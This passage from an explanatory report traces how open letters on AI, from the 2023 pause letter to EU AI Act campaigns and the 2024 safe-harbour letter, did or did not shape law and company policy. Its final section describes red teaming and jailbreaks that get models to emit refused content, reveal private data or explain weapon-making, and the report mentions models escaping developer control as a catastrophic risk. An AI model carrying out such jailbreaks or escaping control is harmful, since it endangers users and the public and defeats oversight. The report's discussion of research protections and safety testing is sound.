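OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment on the day of the launch. At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he said the company was not training it and would not "for some time". He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

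OpenAI briefly seemed to be doing what the signatories wanted, but Altman was describing plans that predated the letter, so the letter could not have prompted them. He gave no end date, offered outsiders no way to verify the claim, and did not credit the letter. His complaint that the letter lacked nuance was fair, because its threshold for the pause was vague. The institute had published a longer paper the day before he spoke, but it recommended government policies and did not settle where the pause should begin.

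The pause letter drew even less interest in Washington. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that lawmakers mostly ignored it. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed reporters to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous year, and said a "comprehensive process" was already under way. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that the signatories seemed to want a whole new system of governance when the country needed to upgrade the efforts it had already started.

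The institute answered such objections by saying that the American efforts were voluntary, so a company following the federal government's risk framework could accept a risk that it was creating for everyone else. That summer the White House obtained safety promises from several leading developers, including a promise of outside testing before release. These came after the letter and resembled its second request, but OpenAI had already used outside testers for GPT-4, and the administration did not attribute the promises to the letter. Aguirre told Axios that they were "not nearly up to the task".

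### The answer from Brussels

The most substantial official reply came in April from twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause, but they agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention.

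The AI Act was built around particular high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The members promised to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models that others can adapt to many purposes. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the EU's AI Act, called the letter's call for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" in remarks reported by Fox News, but he also described it as another signal that politicians needed to pay attention.

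Even so, the acknowledgement supports only the modest claim that the letter probably made the subject more urgent for people who were already rewriting the law. The signatories had asked for a halt, audited protocols and a list of governance measures, and the members' promise does not closely repeat any of these. The members said they were reconsidering the act because powerful AI was spreading and had improved rapidly over the previous year, and they would have had these reasons without the letter.

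The letter also gave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, an opportunity to promote its existing global framework on AI ethics. In the same week, UNESCO called on governments to put the framework into effect, and the institute said UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to do so.

### The argument with the critics

The fiercest criticism of the pause letter came from people whose work it cited. Its first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four criticised the letter in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

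Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, which they had proposed in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what language models can do and hides companies' responsibility for what their products do. They blamed longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, for drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs and artists whose work companies take without payment.

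They wanted regulation that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also said that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that developers should be accountable for what their systems produce.

The institute replied that it was also concerned about present harms and had supported laws against them. It argued that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive" and that companies and governments could work on both. This is logically right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about attention, which is limited. The critics overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability. They were right that the letter offered nothing on workers' conditions or the use of artists' work. The two sides were closer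 on what the law should require than on which danger should come first, and a legislator could have drafted a labelling rule that both would support.

The British Computer Society, a professional body, called the pause unrealistic and helpful to "bad actors". Fortune (2023) reported that the society recalled this criticism in July, when a new letter appeared whose signatories rejected the doomsday predictions of Musk and Altman. The institute answered such objections by saying that only the very largest training runs would stop and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. But it also accepted that the work it wanted from developers and governments would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and a pause long enough to finish that work might also be long enough for a rival to catch up.

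No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Analytics India Magazine that any company that stopped would lose ground to competitors, possibly less scrupulous ones. He suggested that society build a "pause button" in advance instead of relying on companies' goodwill. His idea is close to the tools for slowing AI that another letter requested in July 2026. Aguirre pointed to China, where companies needed official approval before releasing a chatbot, as proof that governments can slow AI if they want to.

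The institute had cited the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s as evidence that a pause could work. But the pause letter's signatories lacked the advantages of Paul Berg's group. Most of them did not train frontier models, and nobody could withhold the developers' funding.

### "Policymaking in the Pause"

On 12 April the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which made seven recommendations for governments to follow, whether or not the laboratories stopped. The recommendations were much more precise than the letter. For example, the institute wanted governments to require a full risk assessment before allowing access to large amounts of specialised computing hardware, and it wanted chips with built-in software that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

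| Recommendation | Nearest law or practice in late 2026 | Link to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, and certification before release | Partly law: Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but no certificate before release | Not shown; the law builds on those of California and New York |
| Risk assessments before access to large amounts of computing power, and identity checks on customers | Not US law; US licences for exporting advanced chips cover only certain destinations | None; the export rules date from 2022 |
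| National AI agencies with powers to investigate and enforce | Partly: the EU has an AI Office with enforcement powers, while Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate | Weak; members of the European Parliament cited the letter, but plans for an EU board predate it |
| Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Not as requested: Illinois can fine developers, and new EU product liability rules cover defective software | Not shown; the EU proposed its rules in 2022 |
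| Compulsory watermarks inside models, to trace leaks | No comparable duty in the Illinois, California or New York laws | No decision to trace |
| Much more public money for technical safety research, including 25% of the resources of national AI laboratories | Partly: Britain funds a national institute, but the 25% share has not become a general rule | Not shown |
| Standards for identifying AI-generated content, and disclosure of chatbots | Partly law: the EU AI Act includes both, and California has had a chatbot disclosure law since 2019 | Weak; the chatbot rules were already law or in draft |

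Governments have moved towards most of these ideas without adopting the most demanding parts. Strict liability, for instance, would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, which is very different from a fine for breaking a reporting rule. The institute also wanted AI systems to put their users' interests first and to reveal when a developer profits from a recommendation. General rules on chatbots don't require this much.

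Even where a law closely matches the paper, it would be hard to credit the institute, which described its recommendations as ones that "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". This was a sensible way to persuade legislators, but it means that the ideas in such a law could have come from any of the other experts. The paper also mentions EU and Californian chatbot rules as models for other governments.

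### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois has come closest to granting the request for independent audits. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

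The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety framework and submit to audits begin a year later.

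Under the Illinois act, a company publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a weapon that contributes to mass casualties. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an auditor then checks whether the company has followed its own framework. This helps outsiders catch a company that breaks its promises, which the 2023 signatories would presumably welcome. But they had asked for protocols shared by all developers, and the institute wanted auditors to certify systems before release. Because the Illinois audit holds each company only to its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass while one with a strict framework fails.

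The California and New York laws explain the origin of the Illinois act much better than the letter does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on those laws, and Dougherty (2026), who reported on the signing for Capitol News Illinois, gives the same origin. The act did come more than three years after the letter, and its requirement for outside audits matches part of the letter's second request. That requirement is new, but audits are a common tool of regulation and many people had proposed them for AI. Crediting the letter would require a sponsor of the bill to say that the letter had influenced them.

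The effect may reach well beyond Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Of the three frontier laws, however, only the Illinois law requires audits, so developers will follow Illinois alone on that requirement.

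Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who is qualified to audit AI systems. AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for people to report misconduct by them. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent bodies that could certify AI systems. Both are closer to what the institute called accredited third-party auditors. However, a register of auditors does not oblige developers to hire one, and Illinois requires an audit but lets each company write the rules for it. A system like the one proposed in 2023 would need qualified auditors, a duty to use them and a common standard for them to apply.

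### Grades for companies that did not comply

In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute launched the AI Safety Index, another way to press its requests without waiting for legislators. A panel of outside experts grades leading AI companies from A to F in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The panel bases its grades on evidence about each company's conduct, including published policies and answers to a questionnaire.

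The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index breaks a request like "write safety protocols" into narrower questions, such as whether a company has published a framework and whether outsiders test its models. If every company ignores a letter, none stands out, but grades show which companies are doing worse than others. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The institute reported that some companies were making incremental progress, but that dangerous gaps remained in risk assessment and in controlling the systems they planned to build.

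The grades are judgements, and the institute that chooses the questions also campaigns for particular answers. The panel can see only what companies publish or agree to reveal, so a good grade may partly reflect openness. The index gives the institute no power over the companies. A company that published a new safety policy after a bad grade might have been responding to the index or preparing for the California law. Only the company could say which, and it would have little reason to credit the institute.

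### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word Statement on AI Risk, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. The head of Anthropic also signed, according to The Conversation.

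Fortune (2023) noted that Altman, who had said the pause letter lacked technical nuance, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk even though it had hardly any. These positions are consistent, because a company that is supposed to stop training needs to know which models are covered, but nobody needs technical detail to agree that extinction would be bad. The signatories didn't say who should do what, so the head of a laboratory could sign the statement and continue training a larger model.

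The organisers deliberately kept the statement short, because a longer text listing policies would have given each expert something to object to. In a note quoted by Vice, they said they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, as cited in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. He believed many people in the field privately held these fears and wrongly thought that few others did.

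Critics saw less honourable motives. The Conversation argued that companies had commercial reasons to manufacture fear, and researchers quoted by Vice complained that the signatories were drawing attention to a hypothetical danger while neglecting problems that some of them had created. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. The suspicion is reasonable for chief executives but less so for the academics, many of whom had no product to sell. The signatories' motives also don't show whether the warning is true.

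Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, then called for an international panel on AI, similar to the UN's panel of climate scientists, to advise governments on its risks and benefits. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it on 26 October in a speech announcing a national AI Safety Institute to examine new models. A few days later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced AI.

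This is a stronger acknowledgement than the pause letter received from any head of government, but the order of events weakens the case that the statement led to the summit. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. Three of the most important signatories had therefore made their case to him in person before they made it in public. His government had also announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and much of the later policy probably grew out of that.

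Some evidence also links the pause letter to the summit. The members of the European Parliament had called for a summit in April after reading the letter, though they asked von der Leyen and Biden, not Sunak. The Future of Life Institute reminded Sunak of its call for a pause when it sent him recommendations for the meeting, and Aguirre told Axios that the British process was now the best chance of slowing AI down. None of this shows that Sunak acted because of either text.

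The second test, match of content, is hardest to apply to the extinction statement. A summit, a research institute, an expert panel or a ban would all count as treating extinction risk as a priority, and perhaps a speech would too. Because the signatories didn't request anything specific, almost any action would fit the statement, and nobody could show that a government had refused it.

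## Letters for and against the EU AI Act, 2023–2026

Letters about the EU AI Act are easier to compare because researchers, companies and rights groups made opposing requests to the same lawmakers, and the adopted text is public. Most of the letters addressed one of two disputes. In 2023 the dispute was over whether the Act should impose duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, which others can adapt to many uses, and in 2025 and 2026 it was over whether to delay the rules for high-risk systems.

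### Duties for the makers of general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal tied most duties to high-risk uses such as hiring. A company that made a model with no particular use in mind did not have these duties, even if someone else built hiring software on it.

Experts objected to this gap early on. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued for regulating these models and cited a warning from ALLAI, which promotes responsible AI, that leaving them out could stifle innovation. The member states were already moving in the same direction, and AlgorithmWatch noted that in December 2022 they agreed in the Council that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. They left the Commission to work out the duties.

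In April 2023 a group of researchers published a policy brief asking lawmakers not to exclude general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the EU AI Act. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, its leaders included the institute's Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, and Timnit Gebru, who had just criticised the pause letter. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports that 57 people and institutions joined them. The brief was effectively an open letter, with named signatories and specific requests.

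Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that some harms are already in a model when a customer receives it. Whatever its later use, a model may produce hate speech, or reveal phone numbers and medical documents memorised in training. A small firm that builds a product on the model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't repair these faults. The researchers therefore wanted duties at every stage, beginning with data collection.

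The researchers also worried about a loophole in the Council's text. A developer could escape its duties by stating in the instructions that it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses", unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform the people they are meant for.

Although they wanted regulation, they also asked lawmakers not to write particular tests into the law, because no agreed method covered the full range of harms. For example, a face-recognition system can score well on a benchmark overall but much worse on racial minorities. A company that only had to pass a narrow test could then stop checking for other harms.

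By the end of June, Parliament had adopted its own version of the Act, which imposed duties on foundation models regardless of their use. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, reported on the executives who signed a letter objecting to it. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, three founders of the French model developer Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

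In their letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, the executives predicted that compliance costs and liability would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They asked lawmakers to put only broad principles in the law and let an EU-level expert body work out the details in dialogue with business. But they also wrote that requirements to test new models for safety before release, take care in building them and label AI-generated content "must be enforced". Most news coverage portrayed the letter as a revolt against regulation, which understated the executives' support for these requirements.

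### What the final text gave each side

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three for every provider: to draw up technical documentation, implement a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The official text of *Article 53*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the documentation to cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

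Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas the pause letter contained no numerical computing threshold.

The researchers got their central request, since the original developer now has duties however the model is used. Article 53 also doesn't exempt a developer that rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, and it doesn't prescribe a benchmark. The researchers had also wanted the rules to cover versatile but mundane tools, such as statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data, but these duties apply only to models that display "significant generality". For most models, the duties concern disclosure and copyright, and a developer can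 satisfy them without making the model any less biased.

The executives lost on the main point, because the Act regulates foundation models regardless of use. But they got much of the structure they had asked for. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models at EU level, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), 13 independent specialists developed the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. The heaviest duties fall on only a few models. The two groups' requests were more compatible than their rhetoric suggested, so both could claim partial success.

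It is much harder to show that either text caused the result. The timing counts against the brief, since the member states had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI four months earlier and Parliament was reportedly considering it too. The best evidence for the brief's influence is that the disclaimer in the Council's text, which the researchers had specifically attacked, was later dropped. Showing that their criticism led to this would still require a negotiator's account, because others in the talks had reasons to close an obvious loophole.

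The executives' letter came before the final agreement, but three national governments, which vote on EU laws, were a more powerful influence on the same side. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Some signatories may have helped to form these governments' views, but the founders of Mistral and a former French minister presumably had more direct ways to influence the French government than an open letter.

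### Calls to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, European companies sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect a month later, and on those for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. According to Euronews (2025), the signatories included chief executives from more than 40 companies, among them ASML, Philips and Mistral. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, published the letter on its website.

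At least 18 of the 50 organisations listed in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* also had a representative who signed the 2023 letter, including Airbus, Carrefour and the German AI Association. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an investor who speaks for the initiative, signed it too. The two letters are best read as stages of one campaign.

This time the companies complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, but did not dispute the Act's principles. They also complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May, had still not appeared. They argued that more time would let companies prepare properly and the Commission simplify the rules further.

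Other businesses made similar appeals. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) describes a statement, published two days earlier, in which technology executives, founders and investors asked for a pause until the law was clearer. Smaller firms, in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, asked to postpone only the high-risk duties. Those duties would apply no earlier than August 2027, and at least six months after standards, guidance and supervised testing schemes were ready.

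The Commission refused the companies' request the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* qualified the refusal with the words "at this stage", and a second spokesperson said all options remained open for the omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law planned for the end of the year.

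On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals answered the companies in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They asked the Commission to enforce the Act as it stood and to propose changes only after a full impact assessment and an open consultation. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, another group of experts urged the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to resist last-minute attacks on the code of practice.

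The code came out on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August, so half of the companies' request had failed. That half probably could never have succeeded, because only Parliament and the Council can change a date in the Act, and they later needed more than five months to agree on a delay.

### The Omnibus and the objections to it

The Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November, four and a half months after its spokesperson ruled out a pause. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and set final start dates in case the standards were late. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and kept only the dates.

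Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which 40 organisations signed, appeared in spring 2026, after Parliament had settled its position and shortly before it began negotiating with the Council. The signatories first objected to the procedure, arguing that the Commission had gone far beyond technical changes without an impact assessment, a proper review or adequate public consultation. The rights groups had asked for an assessment and a consultation in July 2025, so in their view the Commission had ignored that request.

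Their objections to the substance were quite specific:

- A company that decides its own system is not high-risk, although it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, has to register it in a public database. The Commission wanted to delete this duty. Parliament and the Council had restored it, but without some of the information, including the company's reason for the exemption.
- Public bodies that protect fundamental rights would lose the ability to request documents directly from companies and public institutions.
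- Parliament wanted to change how the Act applies to products that have their own safety laws. The groups feared that this would weaken protection from medical AI in particular.

They asked all three institutions to reject the Omnibus. Negotiators instead reached a deal on 7 May, and the new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delays those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

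The registration duty survived in a shorter form. Rights bodies must now send requests under the Act to a market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. Only machinery moved from the Act's main system to its own product law. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for medical devices and other products still in that system, because product law already protects people equally well. Not all the changes favoured companies, as lawmakers also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

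| Text | Request | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues, April 2023 | Put duties on the original developers of general-purpose AI; allow no escape by disclaimer; define the category broadly | Mostly granted, with a narrower definition and light duties for most models |
| *Artificial Intelligence*, June 2023 | Put only broad principles in the law; leave the details to an expert EU body | Binding duties remain, but the AI Office supervises them and a code supplies the details |
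| EU AI Champions Initiative, July 2025 | Delay general-purpose and high-risk duties by two years | No delay for general-purpose models; 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Delay high-risk duties until at least August 2027, and until six months after standards and guidance are ready | New dates fall after August 2027, but do not depend on standards |
| 5Rights Foundation, July 2025 | Do not delay or reopen the Act | Refused, except that general-purpose duties began on time |
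| Amnesty International, spring 2026 | Reject the Omnibus; restore full registration and the powers of rights bodies | Omnibus adopted; registration kept in a reduced form; requests from rights bodies now go through an authority |

### Why the high-risk rules moved

Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reports critics' view that Europe had caved in to Big Tech. The timing seems to support them, since companies asked for a delay in July 2025 and the Commission proposed one in November, but the idea was circulating before the companies asked. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of ministers in early June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. The companies wrote that they welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing enforcement, so they knew the debate had already begun.

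Their wording was not distinctive either. The EU had already postponed some of its sustainability rules through a "stop the clock" law, and Out-Law News describes the Polish proposals as a way to do the same for the AI Act. The smaller firms' request resembles the outcome more closely. They left the general-purpose rules alone, and the Commission's original proposal also included a six-month gap between when standards were ready and when duties for stand-alone systems began. But six months is a common transition period, and the final law did not keep this gap.

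The Omnibus doesn't credit any letter. The lawmakers explain in its preamble that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a strong rival explanation for the delay, because a company without a standard has to work out for itself what counts as an appropriate level of accuracy. Many governments would therefore have wanted a delay even if no company had written a letter.

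In their July 2025 letter, the rights groups disputed that this explanation was innocent, blaming industry for most of the delay in writing standards. If they are right, companies helped create the problem they were complaining about, and the late standards were partly a form of corporate influence rather than an alternative explanation. But the groups supported the accusation mainly by criticizing industry's influence over the standards process, and a committee dominated by companies can be slow for other reasons.

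Politics also favoured a delay. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten packages that the Commission has proposed since February 2025, at the request of national leaders, to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the Commission presented the AI changes as part of that programme and gave competitiveness as the aim. An AI package might well have followed without the letter, though not necessarily with a delay of this length.

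Companies were also lobbying in other ways at the time. IAPP reported that a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple was pressing for a more relaxed approach. Officials who met its lobbyists would have heard much the same arguments as those in the letter, and it is impossible to tell from public documents how much effect each had.

The US government had also criticised European regulation, most visibly in Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. American pressure could explain a general reluctance to enforce the Act, and officials would be unlikely to admit it in a preamble. It explains this delay less convincingly, because the leading American developers had the most to gain from postponing the rules on general-purpose models, and those rules stayed in force. The high-risk rules mattered at least as much to European manufacturers,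 banks and employers.

The evidence that the July 2025 letter caused the delay is therefore weak. The letter may have helped the Commission argue that major European employers wanted a delay, but several governments also wanted one, and a wider deregulation programme and missing standards were further reasons for it. The evidence that the rights groups' 2026 letter restored the registration duty is weaker still, because Parliament and the Council had both restored it before the letter appeared. An earlier campaign by the same groups may have helped, since Access Now, one of the signatories, had made a separate appeal on that point.

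Researchers got what they asked for in 2023 and companies did in 2026, but government positions explain both outcomes better than the letters do. The researchers asked for regulation after member states had accepted the principle, and the companies asked for a delay after Poland and the Czech Republic had proposed one. Because governments with votes in the Council already wanted what the signatories requested, the letters can look more influential than they were. Two disputes over a single law are too few to show whether companies' letters generally do better than those of researchers or rights groups.

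## Two 2024 letters asking companies not to punish researchers and employees

So many governments, companies and rights groups fought over the EU AI Act that any one letter's effect is hard to isolate. The effects of two 2024 letters are easier to isolate because they asked particular companies to change their own rules. In March, researchers asked AI developers not to ban or sue outsiders who test their models in good faith. In June, current and former employees asked developers not to punish staff who warn about risks. A developer could grant most of either request by rewriting a contract or policy, without waiting for lawmakers or competitors.

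### Why terms of service discourage testing

Outsiders find many of the faults in AI models by trying to trigger them. They may look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce material it should refuse) or try to make the model reveal private data. People in the field call this red teaming, after the security practice of simulating an enemy's attack. But a researcher who tries to get hate speech from a chatbot to see how easily others could do it breaks the same rule as a user who wants the hate speech.

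According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues (2024), a company's terms of service allow it to close a researcher's account without giving a reason or take the researcher to court, and developers' documentation doesn't make clear when testing is acceptable. Longpre, Kapoor and their colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while working in the public interest.

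Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. The company repeatedly suspended the artist and co-author Reid Southen without warning after he reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its images. Because Midjourney gave no refunds, the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

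Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other suspensions to protect the people involved, so readers can't verify them. They also heard of subtler effects in informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers test text instead of images because offensive pictures seem more likely to get them into trouble. Others share their findings only with close contacts. Colleagues also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research programmes. Longpre and colleagues concede that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out anyone whom the rules deterred from testing at all. That omission would make the problem look smaller than it is.

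The legal risk came mainly from two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues argue that the risk is real because security researchers had already faced claims under the first law. They add that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its model to gather evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a safety researcher, but the accusation might still worry a cautious university lawyer.

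### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

The researchers published an open letter alongside the paper. Eight of them introduced it in a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post with the same title as the paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Mearian reported that the organisers had sent the letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it had more than 150 signatures early on. The Federation of American Scientists later reported over 350.

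The signatories wanted two protections. The first was a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for reporting a flaw and deciding when to publish it. Longpre and colleagues wrote model wording for companies. Under it, the company would treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

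That last promise is weaker than the letter's own language. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's request for a safe harbour that would "indemnify" research. Indemnifying someone normally means covering their losses, but the model wording contains no promise to pay. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version for a machine learning conference that July, dropped the word from its abstract and referred to "protecting" research instead. A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. A tester who gets an image generator to produce illegal pictures may commit a crime even if the developer approves, so the researchers asked governments for separate guidance on such cases.

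Meta and Anthropic protected some good-faith security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers' conduct to be judged afterwards against published rules, in court if necessary. Anyone who followed the rules would qualify for protection, with or without a university post.

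A promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model, so the second protection, a technical safe harbour, would commit a company to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. This commitment is harder to carry out, because a criminal and a researcher may type the same prompt. The researchers suggested that companies let universities or non-profits vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The letter asked for independent reviewers, partly so that companies could not choose their own evaluators.

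Only the legal protection is a standard that outsiders can check, because anyone can read a policy and see whether it promises not to sue. A company that promises "all reasonable efforts" could still suspend a researcher and call it an honest mistake.

### How seven companies compared

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Their main findings, from early 2024, were as follows.

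| Policy | Companies that had it |
|---|---|
| Legal protection for research on ordinary security flaws | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta |
| Some permission for research on the safety of models | OpenAI, for academic research; Cohere, for stress tests, without an explicit legal promise |
| Some explanation to users of how the company enforces its rules | Google and Inflection |
| A way to appeal against enforcement | OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney |

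The first two rows differ because companies had borrowed their protections from computer security. A developer may thank and even pay someone who reports a security flaw, such as a way to break into another customer's account. But in most cases, a person who reported a safety flaw, such as a way to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, had no protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

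The comparison covers written policies, but companies can be stricter or more lenient in practice. Midjourney had an appeals process and still suspended the most researchers, while OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules against testers. A researcher planning a year of work can't rely on lax enforcement, though, because the company may tighten it at any time.

### OpenAI's change under the four tests

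OpenAI came closest to granting the request. It extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues report that it did so in response to an early draft of their proposal.

The timing therefore supports the idea that the draft influenced the new wording, but not that the letter did, because the letter was not yet public. The new wording matches the request well in covering the kind of research that existing safe harbours left out, but it is still narrower. The word "academic" may exclude an artist such as Southen, and the researchers found the scope ambiguous.

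The acknowledgement comes from the researchers, who had an interest in reporting a success, and not from OpenAI. But their paper was about OpenAI's own policies, so the company could easily have disputed the claim.

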